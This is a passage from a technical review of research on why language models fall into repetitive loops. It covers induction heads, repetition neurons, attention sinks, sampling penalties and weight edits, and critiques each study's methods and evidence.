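To test the idea, they wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and had models complete lists of 25, so the models were certain to run out of correct answers. One prompt was for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They scored the first appearance of each answer as correct or invented, and every later appearance as a repetition. Another set of questions was about made-up people, so no answer could be correct.

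Within a list, the models almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions. The Gemma 4 list of constellations follows much the same order. In biographies of obscure people, repetition built up gradually, with models rephrasing earlier facts before they repeated whole sequences.

Larger Pythia models repeated less but invented more. For the made-up people, invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Longer training had a similar effect. After only 2 to 4 billion training tokens, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself, and later versions gave more answers of both other kinds. The pattern held without the request for 25 answers. As the Pythia models grew, repeated answers fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and invented ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

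Raising the sampling temperature also replaced some repetition with fabrication in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the number of correct answers fell. This is expected if both faults come from missing knowledge, because random sampling adds no knowledge.

The order within a list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows partly from the scoring. An answer can count as a repetition only after it has appeared once, so no list can begin with one. Ivgi and colleagues compared the observed order with a random order, which doesn't have this constraint. This problem doesn't affect the shift from correct to invented answers or the differences between models.

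They also inferred uncertainty from the difficulty of the questions rather than measuring it inside the models. They note that once a model has fallen back on repetition, it may assign high probabilities to the repeated tokens, hiding the uncertainty that led to them. This makes the hypothesis difficult to test from output probabilities alone. The hypothesis is also unlikely to explain every loop. The numerical loops that Duan and colleagues studied can begin with a correct run of repeating digits, where the model has no obvious gap in its knowledge.

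Even where the hypothesis holds, it describes a trigger, which leaves open whether the loops use the same heads.

### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of identical loops in Pythia is the most direct test of whether loops share a mechanism. Because the loops repeat the same words, the words can't account for differences in the model's internal activity.

They took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, cut each to its first 50 characters, and had Pythia-1.4B continue it by greedy decoding for up to 300 tokens. In 82% of cases the model fell into a loop. For each of these, they made two prompts:

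- The natural prompt was the original opening, plus anything the model had written before the loop's first token.
- The copied prompt was the looped phrase written out twice, without the text that had led up to it.

Every copied prompt produced the loop. In one example, the repeated phrase was a sentence about ruthenium complexes being better catalysts than iridium complexes.

The researchers first tracked the model's confidence over ten cycles, averaging across the tokens in each cycle. After natural prompts, the loop tokens had high probability and low entropy from the start. After copied prompts, their probability started much lower and rose steeply, while entropy dropped quickly after the second repetition. By the later cycles, the model was highly confident after both kinds of prompt.

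They then estimated what each attention head contributed. A head's output is a vector, so they trained a mapping for each head that converted this vector into a prediction over the vocabulary. From the prediction, they calculated how strongly the head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the likeliest token that would break it. A positive score favours the loop. Four heads stood out (L4H4 means head 4 in layer 4):

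| Head | After natural prompts | After copied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Jumps at cycle 2, then declines | Strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Jumps at cycle 2, still near 0.15 by cycle 8 | Declines after cycle 2, below 0 by cycle 8 |
| L8H12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | About 0.15 |

Attention heads L4H4 and L9H9 were active in both conditions, but they became active later when the prompt was natural. In that case their activity jumped at the second cycle, once the context held two identical copies of the text, whereas a copied prompt holds two from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop's own first repetitions activate the copying process.

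After natural prompts, most of the remaining heads contributed slightly to the loop, and none worked strongly against it. After copied prompts, most had almost no effect, but a few worked against the loop, with scores as low as −0.18, and their effect grew with each cycle. These may be heads that suppress repetition, but their role is uncertain.

Finally, the researchers replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. When the prompt contained few cycles and p was below 0.5, nearly all outputs still repeated, but often with different words from the greedy loop. With more cycles in the prompt, the two conditions separated. Copied prompts led back to the original phrase even at high values of p, while natural prompts led to more varied text. For example, a natural prompt about a film download produced a loop with a different film title at p = 0.2 and an ordinary sentence about superhero films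 at p = 0.6. The matching copied prompt produced the same download line at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. (The discussion in the paper describes copied loops differently, as changing their words while continuing to repeat, which doesn't match the reported results.)

### How far the differences support separate mechanisms

The gap in early confidence may come partly from how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept a natural prompt only if greedy decoding from it led into a loop, so the text before the loop was known to make the repeated phrase likely. Copied prompts leave that text out. The researchers also counted cycles from different starting points. Cycle 0 is the whole prompt in the natural condition and a single copy of the phrase in the copied condition.

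One process with two starting points would produce curves of the observed shape. For example, suppose a token starts with probability 0.7 after natural text and 0.2 after copied text, and each repetition adds 2 to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in both cases.

| Repetitions | Natural start | Copied start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
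| 3 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.009 |

The copied curve starts lower, rises more steeply and ends in the same place, although the reinforcement is identical. The real curves could still come from two processes, but their shape doesn't require two.

The differences between heads are harder to explain this way, but the method limits what they can show. The researchers trained each mapping to match the model's final prediction, so it may pick up information in a head's output that correlates with the prediction but that later layers never use. A head could also be responding to the prose before the loop, which only natural prompts contain. No one switched off L8H12 or L10H2 to see whether the loop stopped, as other researchers have done with induction heads, so these two heads' scores are only evidence of association.

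Top-p sampling doesn't provide fully independent evidence either, because its effect depends on the token probabilities, which already differed in the early cycles. The probabilities could also explain why the responses to sampling still differed after several cycles, when average confidence had become similar, because an average can hide one very improbable token. If all 25 tokens in a cycle have probability 0.96, the chance of another round under plain sampling is 36%. If 24 tokens are virtually certain and one has probability 0.01, the average is still about 0.96, but the chance of another round is 1%. Comparing the least probable token in each cycle would show whether this accounts for the difference.

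The results also varied with model size. Pythia-70M looped on 98.9% of the original sentences, usually in very short cycles. It relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and its responses to top-p sampling were more alike across them. Two mechanisms may become distinct only in larger models, or very short cycles may fill the context with copies so quickly that a natural prompt soon resembles a copied one. Pythia-6.9B was more like the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with some signs of the same contrast between many weakly active heads and a few strong ones. But the researchers tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B on only 1,000 sentences, and they ran Pythia-6.9B at reduced numerical precision, which they warn may have affected the results.

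In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues write that Mahaut and Franzon found that the copying circuit develops late in training, while natural repetition appears very early and involves attention collapsing onto uninformative tokens such as newlines. This would be stronger evidence for separate mechanisms, since a process that exists before the copying circuit can't depend on it. It would also fit Ivgi and colleagues' observation that a Pythia model mostly repeated itself near the start of training. But in the version of the study that reports the four heads, Mahaut and Franzon leave the development of repetition during training to future work, so Zhang and colleagues are probably describing a later revision.

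There is still reasonable evidence that the two kinds of loop begin differently and partly share a later stage. After natural prompts, the shared heads contributed little until the context held two copies, so other parts of the model probably account for most of the early repetition. The later stages also differ, because L8H12 stayed active only after natural prompts and L4H4 stayed strong only after copied ones. A firmer test would be to remove the heads found in one condition and check whether loops in the other also stop.

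### Sampling rules and penalties as probes

Changing the rule that picks each token can show how strongly a model tends to keep repeating a loop. Chen and Wang measured this in the eleven models they fed repeated text. The prompts contained little else, so the results apply most directly to loops copied from the prompt.

The log-odds of the loop token rose steeply over the first few repetitions and then kept climbing slowly in most models. After 200 repetitions, the typical value was between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At log-odds of 6, the chance that the model writes a different token is about 1 in 400, and at 18 it is about 1 in 66 million.

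The typical token had a probability above 0.9 from the first repetition, enough for top-p sampling at 0.9 to discard every alternative. The model can still leave the loop until every token in the cycle passes that threshold, and the least certain tokens took longer to pass it. In half of the sentences, every token had passed it after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

Top-p turns out not to be necessary for long loops. Chen and Wang had two models write 360 structured outputs each, such as tables and lists, and counted the loops that ran to the length limit:

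| Sampling rule | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings (temperature 0.6 with top-p) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no tokens removed | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no tokens removed | 24 | 0 |

Restoring the discarded tokens at the same temperature prevented relatively few of these loops, while raising the temperature to 1 prevented many more. At the default settings, then, the loops persist mostly because the model already assigns high probability to the repeated tokens, and the low temperature raises it further.

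Repetition penalties allow a more precise measurement because they subtract a known amount from a token's score before sampling. With top-p at 0.9, a token is certain to be the only option once its probability reaches 0.9. A fixed penalty of 2 raises that threshold to 0.985, but self-reinforcement often pushes a token's probability well above it. In ten of the eleven models, a fixed penalty of 1 left between 77% and 100% of the tested loops with no exit during the last ten repetitions. With a penalty that grew each time a token appeared anywhere in the context, every tested loop had an exit during those repetitions.

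A widely used penalty called DRY ("don't repeat yourself") penalizes a token more heavily the longer the repeated passage it would extend. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of repeated tokens at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In four sets of outputs, it reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109. Every remaining loop had at most seven tokens between these marks, too few for the penalty to become large.

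Some outputs seem to have moved from one loop to another. Under DRY, the number of loops with at most five tokens between marks rose from 70 to 83, and Chen and Wang suggest that an output steered away from one loop can fall into another with shorter runs. Similarly, with Mahaut and Franzon's natural prompts, low values of p changed the repeated phrase but did not stop the repetition. The survival calculation for a given phrase therefore covers only escape from that phrase, not escape from the tendency to loop.

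DRY also interfered with useful copying. On the MATH-500 set of math problems, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 83.0% to 68.8%. In one solution, the model correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Chen and Wang tried a different penalty that does not depend on match length beyond a minimum, but grows with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. Used without DRY, it kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the default on all four combinations of model and math test, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs from five models looped to the length limit. The number of recurrences evidently separates loops from useful copying better than match length does, although this penalty still blocked about half of the verbatim copying that users might legitimately request.

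Like training against repetition, a sampling penalty can stop loops whatever their internal cause. But it may not stop the copying it penalises. When a task required a fixed note in every record, models running with the DRY penalty put extra spaces into the later copies, which broke the exact match but left the wording much the same.

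## Switching off or altering internal components

The scores for Pythia's attention heads show which heads favoured the repeated token, but not whether the loops depended on those heads. To test this, researchers change part of a model while it is running and check whether the output changes.

Studies that switch off or alter internal components use three main methods. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies a component's output from one run into the other. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the residual stream to strengthen or weaken whatever that direction represents.

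A component is needed for a loop if removing it ends the loop. It is sufficient if activating it makes the model loop when it otherwise would not. A component can have one of these properties without the other. If two attention heads copy the same phrase, the loop may continue when either one is removed. In that case neither is needed, although each may be sufficient. If a loop requires a head to find the earlier phrase and certain neurons to make the word that followed it more likely, both parts are needed but neither is sufficient alone.

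Both tests can mislead when the change damages the model. A badly damaged model may stop looping only because it can no longer write its usual text. Damage can also cause loops, as Lee and colleagues found when they removed parts of a Llama model to save computation. In a good experiment, researchers therefore also make the same change to randomly chosen components of the same kind and check that the model still handles ordinary tasks.

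### How an induction head copies a phrase

Take the text "red fox ran. red", and treat each word and the full stop as one token. Copying takes three steps:

1. At "fox", a head in an earlier layer copies information from the previous position. The vector at "fox" now also records that "red" came just before it.
2. At the second "red", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "fox" matches, so the head gives that position most of its attention.
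3. The head adds information about "fox" to the residual stream at the current position, which raises the score of "fox" as the next token.

Once the model has written "fox", the same steps promote "ran", and then the full stop. After the full stop they promote "red", because "red" followed the full stop the first time, and the sequence starts again. In the next round two earlier positions match, and both make the same continuation more likely.

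Suppose the rest of the model gives "fox" log-odds of −2, a probability of 12%. If the induction head adds 3 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 73%. Ablating the head returns the probability to 12%, and greedy decoding will probably pick another word.

Activation patching can measure how much of such an effect one head accounts for. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, used random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then returns. In a corrupted version, they replaced B with another random token. They then ran the corrupted version again with a single head's output copied from the clean run, and calculated

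I = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the model's score for B. If the score is 8 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 5 with the patch, I is 0.5, so the head restores half of the lost score. This is a test of what one head can restore by itself, and it doesn't show whether the model could manage without the head. Wang and colleagues classed the 2% of heads with the highest values as induction heads. Most were in the middle and later layers.

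### Induction heads in instructed repetition

Wang and colleagues studied repetition on request by telling five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. For the longer requests, they also supplied the first eight tokens of the answer. The models usually repeated the token too many times, and the excess grew sharply as the requested number rose, but they often stopped early when the token was rare.

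The researchers then measured what share of the total importance of all heads belonged to the induction heads. They call the heads toxic when this share reaches 65%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose sharply during a request for 512 repetitions and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. We would expect this whether or not the heads cause runaway loops, since only the repetition task consists of copying. The mathematical argument that toxic heads make the output collapse doesn't establish that they cause the loops either, because it assumes that the repeated token already has a probability close to 1.

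Wang and colleagues' intervention is better evidence. At generation step t, they divided each induction head's output by log(t + 2), so the heads weakened as the answer grew longer. With natural logarithms, a head keeps about 22% of its strength at step 100. When asked for 512 repetitions, the unmodified model produced more than 512, while the modified model stopped after 118.9 on average. This average doesn't match the statement in the paper's text that the modified model followed requests accurately up to 512. Perplexity on ordinary writing barely changed, from 2.21 to 2.25.

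Halving the heads' output throughout didn't stop the runaway repetition. Dividing it by the step number t did, but only after 186.7 repetitions. Dividing by t leaves the heads with 1% of their strength at step 100, so if their dominance were all that kept the repetition going, it should have stopped sooner. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with randomly chosen heads. Their results show that weakening this set of heads can end instructed repetition, but weakening other heads might have worked as well.

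### Repetition neurons at different depths

Neurons offer a finer target than heads because a model has far more of them. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched for neurons that become more active when a model starts to loop. They used four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3-1.8B. For each model, they sampled ten opening tokens at random, let the model continue, and collected 1,000 texts in which the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals. These loops were spontaneous, since the prompts neither asked for repetition nor contained it, but the random openings were unlike most real prompts.

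Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, applied the same search to LLaMA-3.1-8B. They defined the onset of a loop as the point where the repeated sequence begins for the second time, and scored each neuron by

Δ = (mean activation over the 30 tokens after the onset) − (mean activation over the 30 tokens before it).

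The neurons with the largest differences are called repetition neurons. The earlier work found them mainly in the middle and final layers, and Hiraoka and Inui suggested that the middle ones detect repetition while the final ones reproduce it. A high score shows only that a neuron's activity rises during a loop, so Doan and colleagues grouped these neurons by depth and set the activity of groups to zero.

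The researchers tested the altered model in three ways. First, the model classified short sequences after seeing ten labelled examples, in which patterned sequences such as "XHXH" had one label and random ones such as "ZEWF" had another. Second, it translated text into English, and the researchers scored the results with BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Third, they took 100 texts in which the model had fallen into a loop under greedy decoding, went back to the start of each loop, altered the model there and let it continue.

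| Components removed | Change in share of patterned sequences recognised | Change in BLEU | Effect on the model's own loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early repetition neurons | −0.02 to +0.01 | Not given | Very little |
| Middle repetition neurons | −0.07 to −0.02 | −0.8 to +0.2 | Fewer loops |
| Late repetition neurons | −0.68 to −0.38 | −12.0 to −3.6 | Up to 40% fewer loops |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −0.77 to −0.53 | Not given | Sharp drop |

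The classification and translation figures come from removing 250 of the model's 458,752 neurons. Removing 250 random neurons did little harm to classification. The top 3% of induction heads is 31 heads.

The late neurons evidently matter a great deal for using patterns in general, so a drop in looping after their removal may partly reflect damage to the model. Removing the middle neurons reduced loops but hardly affected the other two tasks, which suggests that they have a more specific role in repetition. This fits the idea that middle neurons detect repetition. The classification results don't fit it, because a model that had lost its detectors should have trouble recognising "XHXH". Doan and colleagues describe their results in one place as contrary to this division of labour and in another as revealing it. The two tasks may depend on different neurons.

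The evidence on heads is also mixed. Removing randomly chosen heads reduced the loops somewhat, but less than removing induction heads did. When Doan and colleagues removed more than the top 3% of induction heads, repetition increased again. They take this as a sign that only a few heads are responsible for the loops. But if the other heads were irrelevant, removing them too should have made no difference. The increase suggests that some of them help prevent repetition, or that a sufficiently damaged model repeats for other reasons.

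### Repetition features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. *Understanding the Repeat Curse* (Yao et al., 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features associated with repetition.

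*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yao and colleagues used the models' token scores to choose layers, then looked in those layers for features that became active on repetitive sequences. Suppressing the features reduced repetition, which is evidence that the repetition depended on them. Wang and colleagues list using such features among the known ways to produce excessive repetition, which suggests that activating them may be enough to cause it.

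The repetitive sequences in this work were constructed, so the features may be involved in continuing repetition that is already in the context and may not explain much about how a loop begins. (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also describe Hiraoka and Inui's texts as constructed, but the models generated those loops themselves.) Features also differ in kind from heads and neurons. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons, and its activity can reflect what several heads have written to the residual stream. Studies that find a repetition feature and studies that find a repetition neuron may therefore be describing the same process.

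### When removing induction heads increases repetition

An informal experiment on GPT-2 gave the opposite result to the one for Llama. An independent researcher removed the six strongest induction heads from GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. The local repetition rate, which counts tokens that recur within about 20 tokens, rose by 0.31. Removing other heads at random lowered it by 0.02. Given the prompt "The capital of India is", the original model continued with "home", while the altered model repeated "India".

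The random comparison is a strength that the study of instructed repetition lacks. But the measure is a poor guide to loops because it counts every nearby recurrence, including common words such as "the", so a text can score highly without ever becoming periodic. The effect peaked with about four heads removed, and it was smaller in GPT-2 medium. The researcher also restored the removed heads' original outputs and recovered 96.5% of the difference, but this adds little because it mostly undoes the ablation. The work is a brief project on models from 2019 by someone learning the methods, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a proper test for loops.

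Still, the result is plausible. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses earlier occurrences of words to keep track of a text's theme. Without its induction heads, the model may lose track of the theme and fall back on a few likely words. The timing of the two experiments also differed, since Doan and colleagues removed heads when a loop was starting, whereas the GPT-2 researcher ran the model without them from the beginning of the text. Induction heads could help a model avoid repeating itself in normal writing but sustain a loop once the context is repetitive.

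If that is right, models can repeat themselves without their main copying heads, so the copying account doesn't explain all repetition. But the GPT-2 result is about words recurring close together, so it is only weak evidence that verbatim loops have a second mechanism.

### Hiding the repeated text from attention

An attention head can copy only text that it can access. While a model writes, the software keeps a cache of keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to draw on earlier text. In *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), software detects when the model is looping and deletes most of the recent repetition from this cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens and a sparse sample of older text, then lets the model continue. All heads lose access to the deleted text at once.

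The researchers tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on long prompts designed to provoke loops. One task was to extract data into a strict format, and the other was to revise and expand a text repeatedly. With the ordinary cache and greedy decoding, both models looped every time on the first task and in about 94% of cases on the second. With the deletions, they looped in 1.3% to 2.7% of cases. Pruning the cache continuously, without waiting for signs of a loop, left the rate at 79.8%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on removing the right text at the right moment, not simply on having a smaller cache.

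This is good evidence that continued access to the repeated text helps sustain a loop. The size of the effect is less clear, because the software decides when to intervene using two of the measures, and the same thresholds, that the researchers use to count loops. It intervened 4.8 times per output on average, so evidently a single deletion often wasn't enough, and the model either kept repeating or soon began again.

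Xu, Wu and colleagues report that some heads concentrate their attention on the repeated text, but the deletions affect every head, so they can't show which heads matter. The researchers also argue that reusing the cache reinforces loops. Reusing a full cache can't do this by itself, since it only saves the model from recalculating the same vectors, but discarding part of the cache does change the output. On the revision task, a method that keeps the tokens receiving the most attention raised Qwen's loop rate from 93.5% to 99.8%. A method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens raised it to 97.2% too, so selecting text by attention accounts for at most part of the increase.

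### When repetition makes a model stop repeating

Repetition in the context doesn't always lead to more repetition. Some models eventually drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a single word many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, normally the first in the text, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning. Sinks seem to help models write fluently by giving attention heads somewhere to direct attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

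In LLaMA-2, the attention sink forms in two stages. Heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so its vector differs from the others. In the next layer, a neuron responds to this difference and adds very large values to the token's residual stream. Heads in later layers then attend strongly to that position.

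A long run of one token imitates the first token. A head's output is a weighted average over the positions it attends to, and when nearly all of them hold the same token, the average is close to what that token would produce alone. Suppose a prompt begins with five other tokens, each with 20 times as much attention weight as one copy of the repeated token. After n copies, the opening's share of the attention is

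100 / (100 + n).

The share is 91% after 10 copies, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that the final token's vector approaches the vector the token has on its own as the number of copies grows without limit. At some point the sink neurons respond to the repeated tokens as they would to a first token, and the model's behaviour changes. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Wang and colleagues asked for no more than 512 repetitions, so their finding that Llama 3 repeats for too long doesn't conflict with the figure of 4,000.

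Ablating the sink neurons removed the very large values from both the first token and the repeated ones, so the same neurons produce them in both cases. Yona and colleagues then held a sink neuron at its normal value everywhere except at the first token. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word as instructed. Most scores on standard tests changed by less than one point, and none changed by more than two.

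The account has limits. Some words, such as "dust", don't produce sinks in LLaMA-2 no matter how often they repeat, and the first layer works differently in the other models. The theorem is about a single repeated token, so it doesn't directly apply to a repeated sentence, which contains different tokens.

In this case, the neurons that respond to repetition help to end it, so a component that is highly active during repetition may be counteracting it. But ending one loop doesn't guarantee normal text. In one example, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating "poem", began a passage about the nineteenth-century United States, and then repeated two sentences about social change and industrial growth. The attention-sink account explains why the first repetition ended but not why the second began.

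### Early signals in the residual stream

The components discussed so far, apart from the sink neurons, are mostly in the middle and later layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of a loop in earlier layers. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream at positions one cycle apart, such as the same word in two successive copies of a phrase. In a loop, these contributions change little between cycles. The researchers then searched for the layer where the changes were smallest and steadiest compared with normal output.

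This layer was always among the first four for loops, and between layers 9 and 18 for normal outputs. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text, to describe a picture and then write a word exactly ten times, the pattern across layers resembled the one for ordinary requests. The early signal therefore isn't just a response to repeated words, although this comparison used only five prompts.

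To test whether the signal matters, the researchers used pairs of inputs that were identical except for text added to one of them, designed to cause a loop. At the first layer, they replaced the values of selected coordinates (individual entries in the residual stream's vector) in the looping run with those from the normal run. They then did the reverse by adding the difference between the runs to the normal one. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random coordinates.

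| Run | Intervention | Outputs that looped | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | None | 100% | 4,096 |
| Looping | Selected coordinates restored to normal | 20% | 828 |
| Looping | Random coordinates restored to normal | 60% | 2,462 |
| Normal | None | 0% | 11 |
| Normal | Loop signal added to selected coordinates | 0% | 2 |
| Normal | Loop signal added to random coordinates | 0% | 11 |

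Restoring the selected coordinates ended 80% of the loops, compared with 40% for random ones. The paper doesn't state the number of pairs, but the percentages and average lengths fit five pairs or a multiple of five. With five pairs, the gap would be two outputs, which could easily be chance. With 25 pairs, it would be ten outputs, which would be much more convincing.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that these coordinates are important for the loop but not sufficient to cause one. The claim that they are important is reasonable if the sample was large enough, but the claim that they are not sufficient is less secure, because adding the signal broke the output, which ended after two tokens, too soon to loop. A smaller addition that left the text readable would be a fairer test.

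The coordinates may also carry information about the trigger, the added text that was present in only one input of each pair. Restoring normal values could therefore end a loop by keeping some of that information from reaching later layers. In the one pair that the researchers print, the normal reply is "hello" five times followed by an exclamation mark, and the looping reply is "hello" without end. Both replies repeat, and they differ mainly in whether the model stops. So for this pair at least, the change may have restored the model's ability to finish without changing its tendency to repeat.

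The researchers also used the finding to develop a general remedy. For each model, they chose one early layer and 5% of its coordinates, then weakened those coordinates by about 73% while the model generated text. They tested this on loops caused by altered images and by two ways of adding text. The table gives the share of outputs that looped before and after the change.

| Model | Altered images | Added text, method A | Added text, method B |
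|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92% → 16% | 96% → 56% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 60% | 32% → 28% |
| LLaVA-7B | 88% → 8% | 76% → 0% | Not tested |

The reduction averages 57 percentage points, but it is about 85 points for images and 40 for text. The loops may have partly different causes, or the remedy may work best on images because the researchers chose the layer and coordinates using loops from altered images. The settings also matter. Weakening 20% of the coordinates in Qwen2.5-VL-3B lowered the rate for method A from 60% to 28%, but raised it for method B from 28% to 36%, slightly above the rate with no remedy.

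Even so, intervening on coordinates chosen from image-triggered loops did reduce most text-triggered loops, which suggests that the two kinds share something. The overlap may be narrow, because the researchers kept only triggers that made a model repeat one or two tokens at least ten times in a row. Sentence-length loops and loops without a deliberate trigger could depend on other signals.

### One pathway or rival pathways

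Most of these findings could belong to one pathway. The survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues places many of the middle and late neurons downstream of induction heads, and the early layers would supply those heads with information about which token came before each position.

Doan and colleagues found some support for the link from heads to neurons by removing induction heads and late repetition neurons together. In three of the five classification tasks, recognition of patterned sequences fell by more than 90%, further than with either removal alone. They infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if one part acted only through the other, and the experiment had fully disabled either, removing both would have had no greater effect than removing one. The larger drop could mean that heads and neurons contribute partly separately.

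The result could also mean that each removal was incomplete. If 30% of the signal survives the loss of the heads and 40% survives the loss of the neurons, a chain would still pass on 12% with both removed. The results fit a chain and two parallel contributions about equally well. They also come from classifying short sequences, a task in which the model doesn't loop.

The early-layer signal is harder to explain. Within the calculation of a single token, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so induction heads in the middle of the model can't produce a signal in the first layers. The signal could provide information that those heads use to find a match. It could also be a result of the loop, since each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, and repetitive text will produce repetitive early activity whatever caused the repetition. Or it could come from the trigger.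 To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to look for the same signal in spontaneous loops, which have no deliberate trigger.

Attention sinks are the clearest case of a separate circuit. They begin with different heads, rely on their own neurons and make the model less likely to keep repeating the token. They explain why a particular kind of repetition ends, so they don't compete with the copying account of loops.

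These findings are hard to combine because the researchers obtained their loops in different ways. Wang and colleagues asked for repetition, Yao and colleagues constructed it, and both Zhang, Zhou and colleagues and Xu, Wu and colleagues provoked it. Only the work on repetition neurons changed components in loops that a model had fallen into by itself. Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of matched natural and copied loops suggests that this difference matters, because the heads shared by both kinds became active only after a natural loop had repeated once. Interventions on text that is already repetitive may therefore have found the components that sustain loops and missed the ones that start them.

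There is fairly good evidence that a shared stage sustains verbatim loops. Weakening induction heads, removing repetition neurons and hiding the repeated text all reduce repetition, and each would interrupt copying at a different point. The evidence that these parts form a single chain is weaker, because researchers mostly tested them in different models. It would be useful to remove the induction heads during a spontaneous loop in LLaMA-3.1-8B and record whether the repetition neurons become less active. If they did, the neurons' activity could then be restored with the heads still removed. If the loop resumed, that would show that the heads act through the neurons as part of one pathway. If the neurons stayed active without the heads, something else must be driving them.

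## Permanent weight edits tested on whole outputs

Most of the interventions described so far acted on a model while it was running, often on text that was already repetitive. A permanent weight edit acts from the first token, so it can prevent a loop from starting as well as weaken one that has begun. Lazaridis and colleagues made such edits to four Gemma 4 models, had the edited models write complete answers, and counted the loops.

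The tests used eight prompts that ask for lists. Some lists were long or hard to recall, such as every episode of *The Wire* or *Firefly*, the 88 constellations and the 151 original Pokémon. Others, such as the noble gases, rarely caused loops and were used to check for damage from an edit. Each model answered every prompt with eight random seeds, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. This gave 128 outputs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long.

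The type of loop varied with the model. E2B, the smallest, produced only list collapses, nearly all on the constellations. E4B mostly produced list collapses on *Firefly*. The 26B model produced only verbatim loops, mostly on *The Wire*, and the 31B model produced both types.

### Choosing what to edit

For each model, the researchers took one looping output, zeroed each layer's attention or MLP output in turn, and measured how much this changed the probability of the loop's next token. This led them to layer 36 of 60 in the 31B model and layer 18 of 42 in E4B.

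They then scored every neuron in the candidate layers. Write a(p) for a neuron's activation at position p and P(t) for the probability of the loop token. The score is

Δ = −Σ a(p) × ∂ log P(t) / ∂a(p), summed over positions p.

The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the neuron's activation, so multiplying it by the change in activation estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. For example, if a neuron has activation 2 at a single position and the derivative there is 0.3, switching it off changes the activation by −2, which gives a score of −0.6. This should multiply the loop token's probability by about e^(−0.6), or 0.55. A negative score therefore marks a neuron that promotes the loop. Because the estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, the researchers tested the leading candidates by editing them and generating whole outputs.

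The 26B model needed a different score because it is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the 128 feed-forward blocks, or experts, in a layer. The researchers looked for experts that the router used much more often during a loop than before it. The three they selected went from receiving under 6% of tokens to over 60%. But these figures come from one output, in which an 11-token phrase repeated about 19 times. An expert that normally handles seven of those eleven tokens would reach 64% even if it had nothing to do with repetition.

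### Development results and held-out results

The edits rescaled what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A negative factor reverses this contribution and a factor above 1 amplifies it.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 development outputs | Loops in 96 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, one neuron | Reverse a neuron in layer 10 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B, two neurons | Reverse the same neuron at 80% strength and triple one in layer 12 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
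| E4B | Zero 3 neurons in layer 18 | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Disable 3 experts in layers 21 and 22 | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The researchers chose the edits using the development outputs. When the best of many variants is kept, some of its success on those outputs will be luck, so they fixed the edits before running a held-out test with new seeds and six new prompts. Four of the prompts reworded earlier ones, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. Across the four models, with the two-neuron edit for E2B, 46 of 384 outputs looped without the edits and 12 of 384 looped with them.

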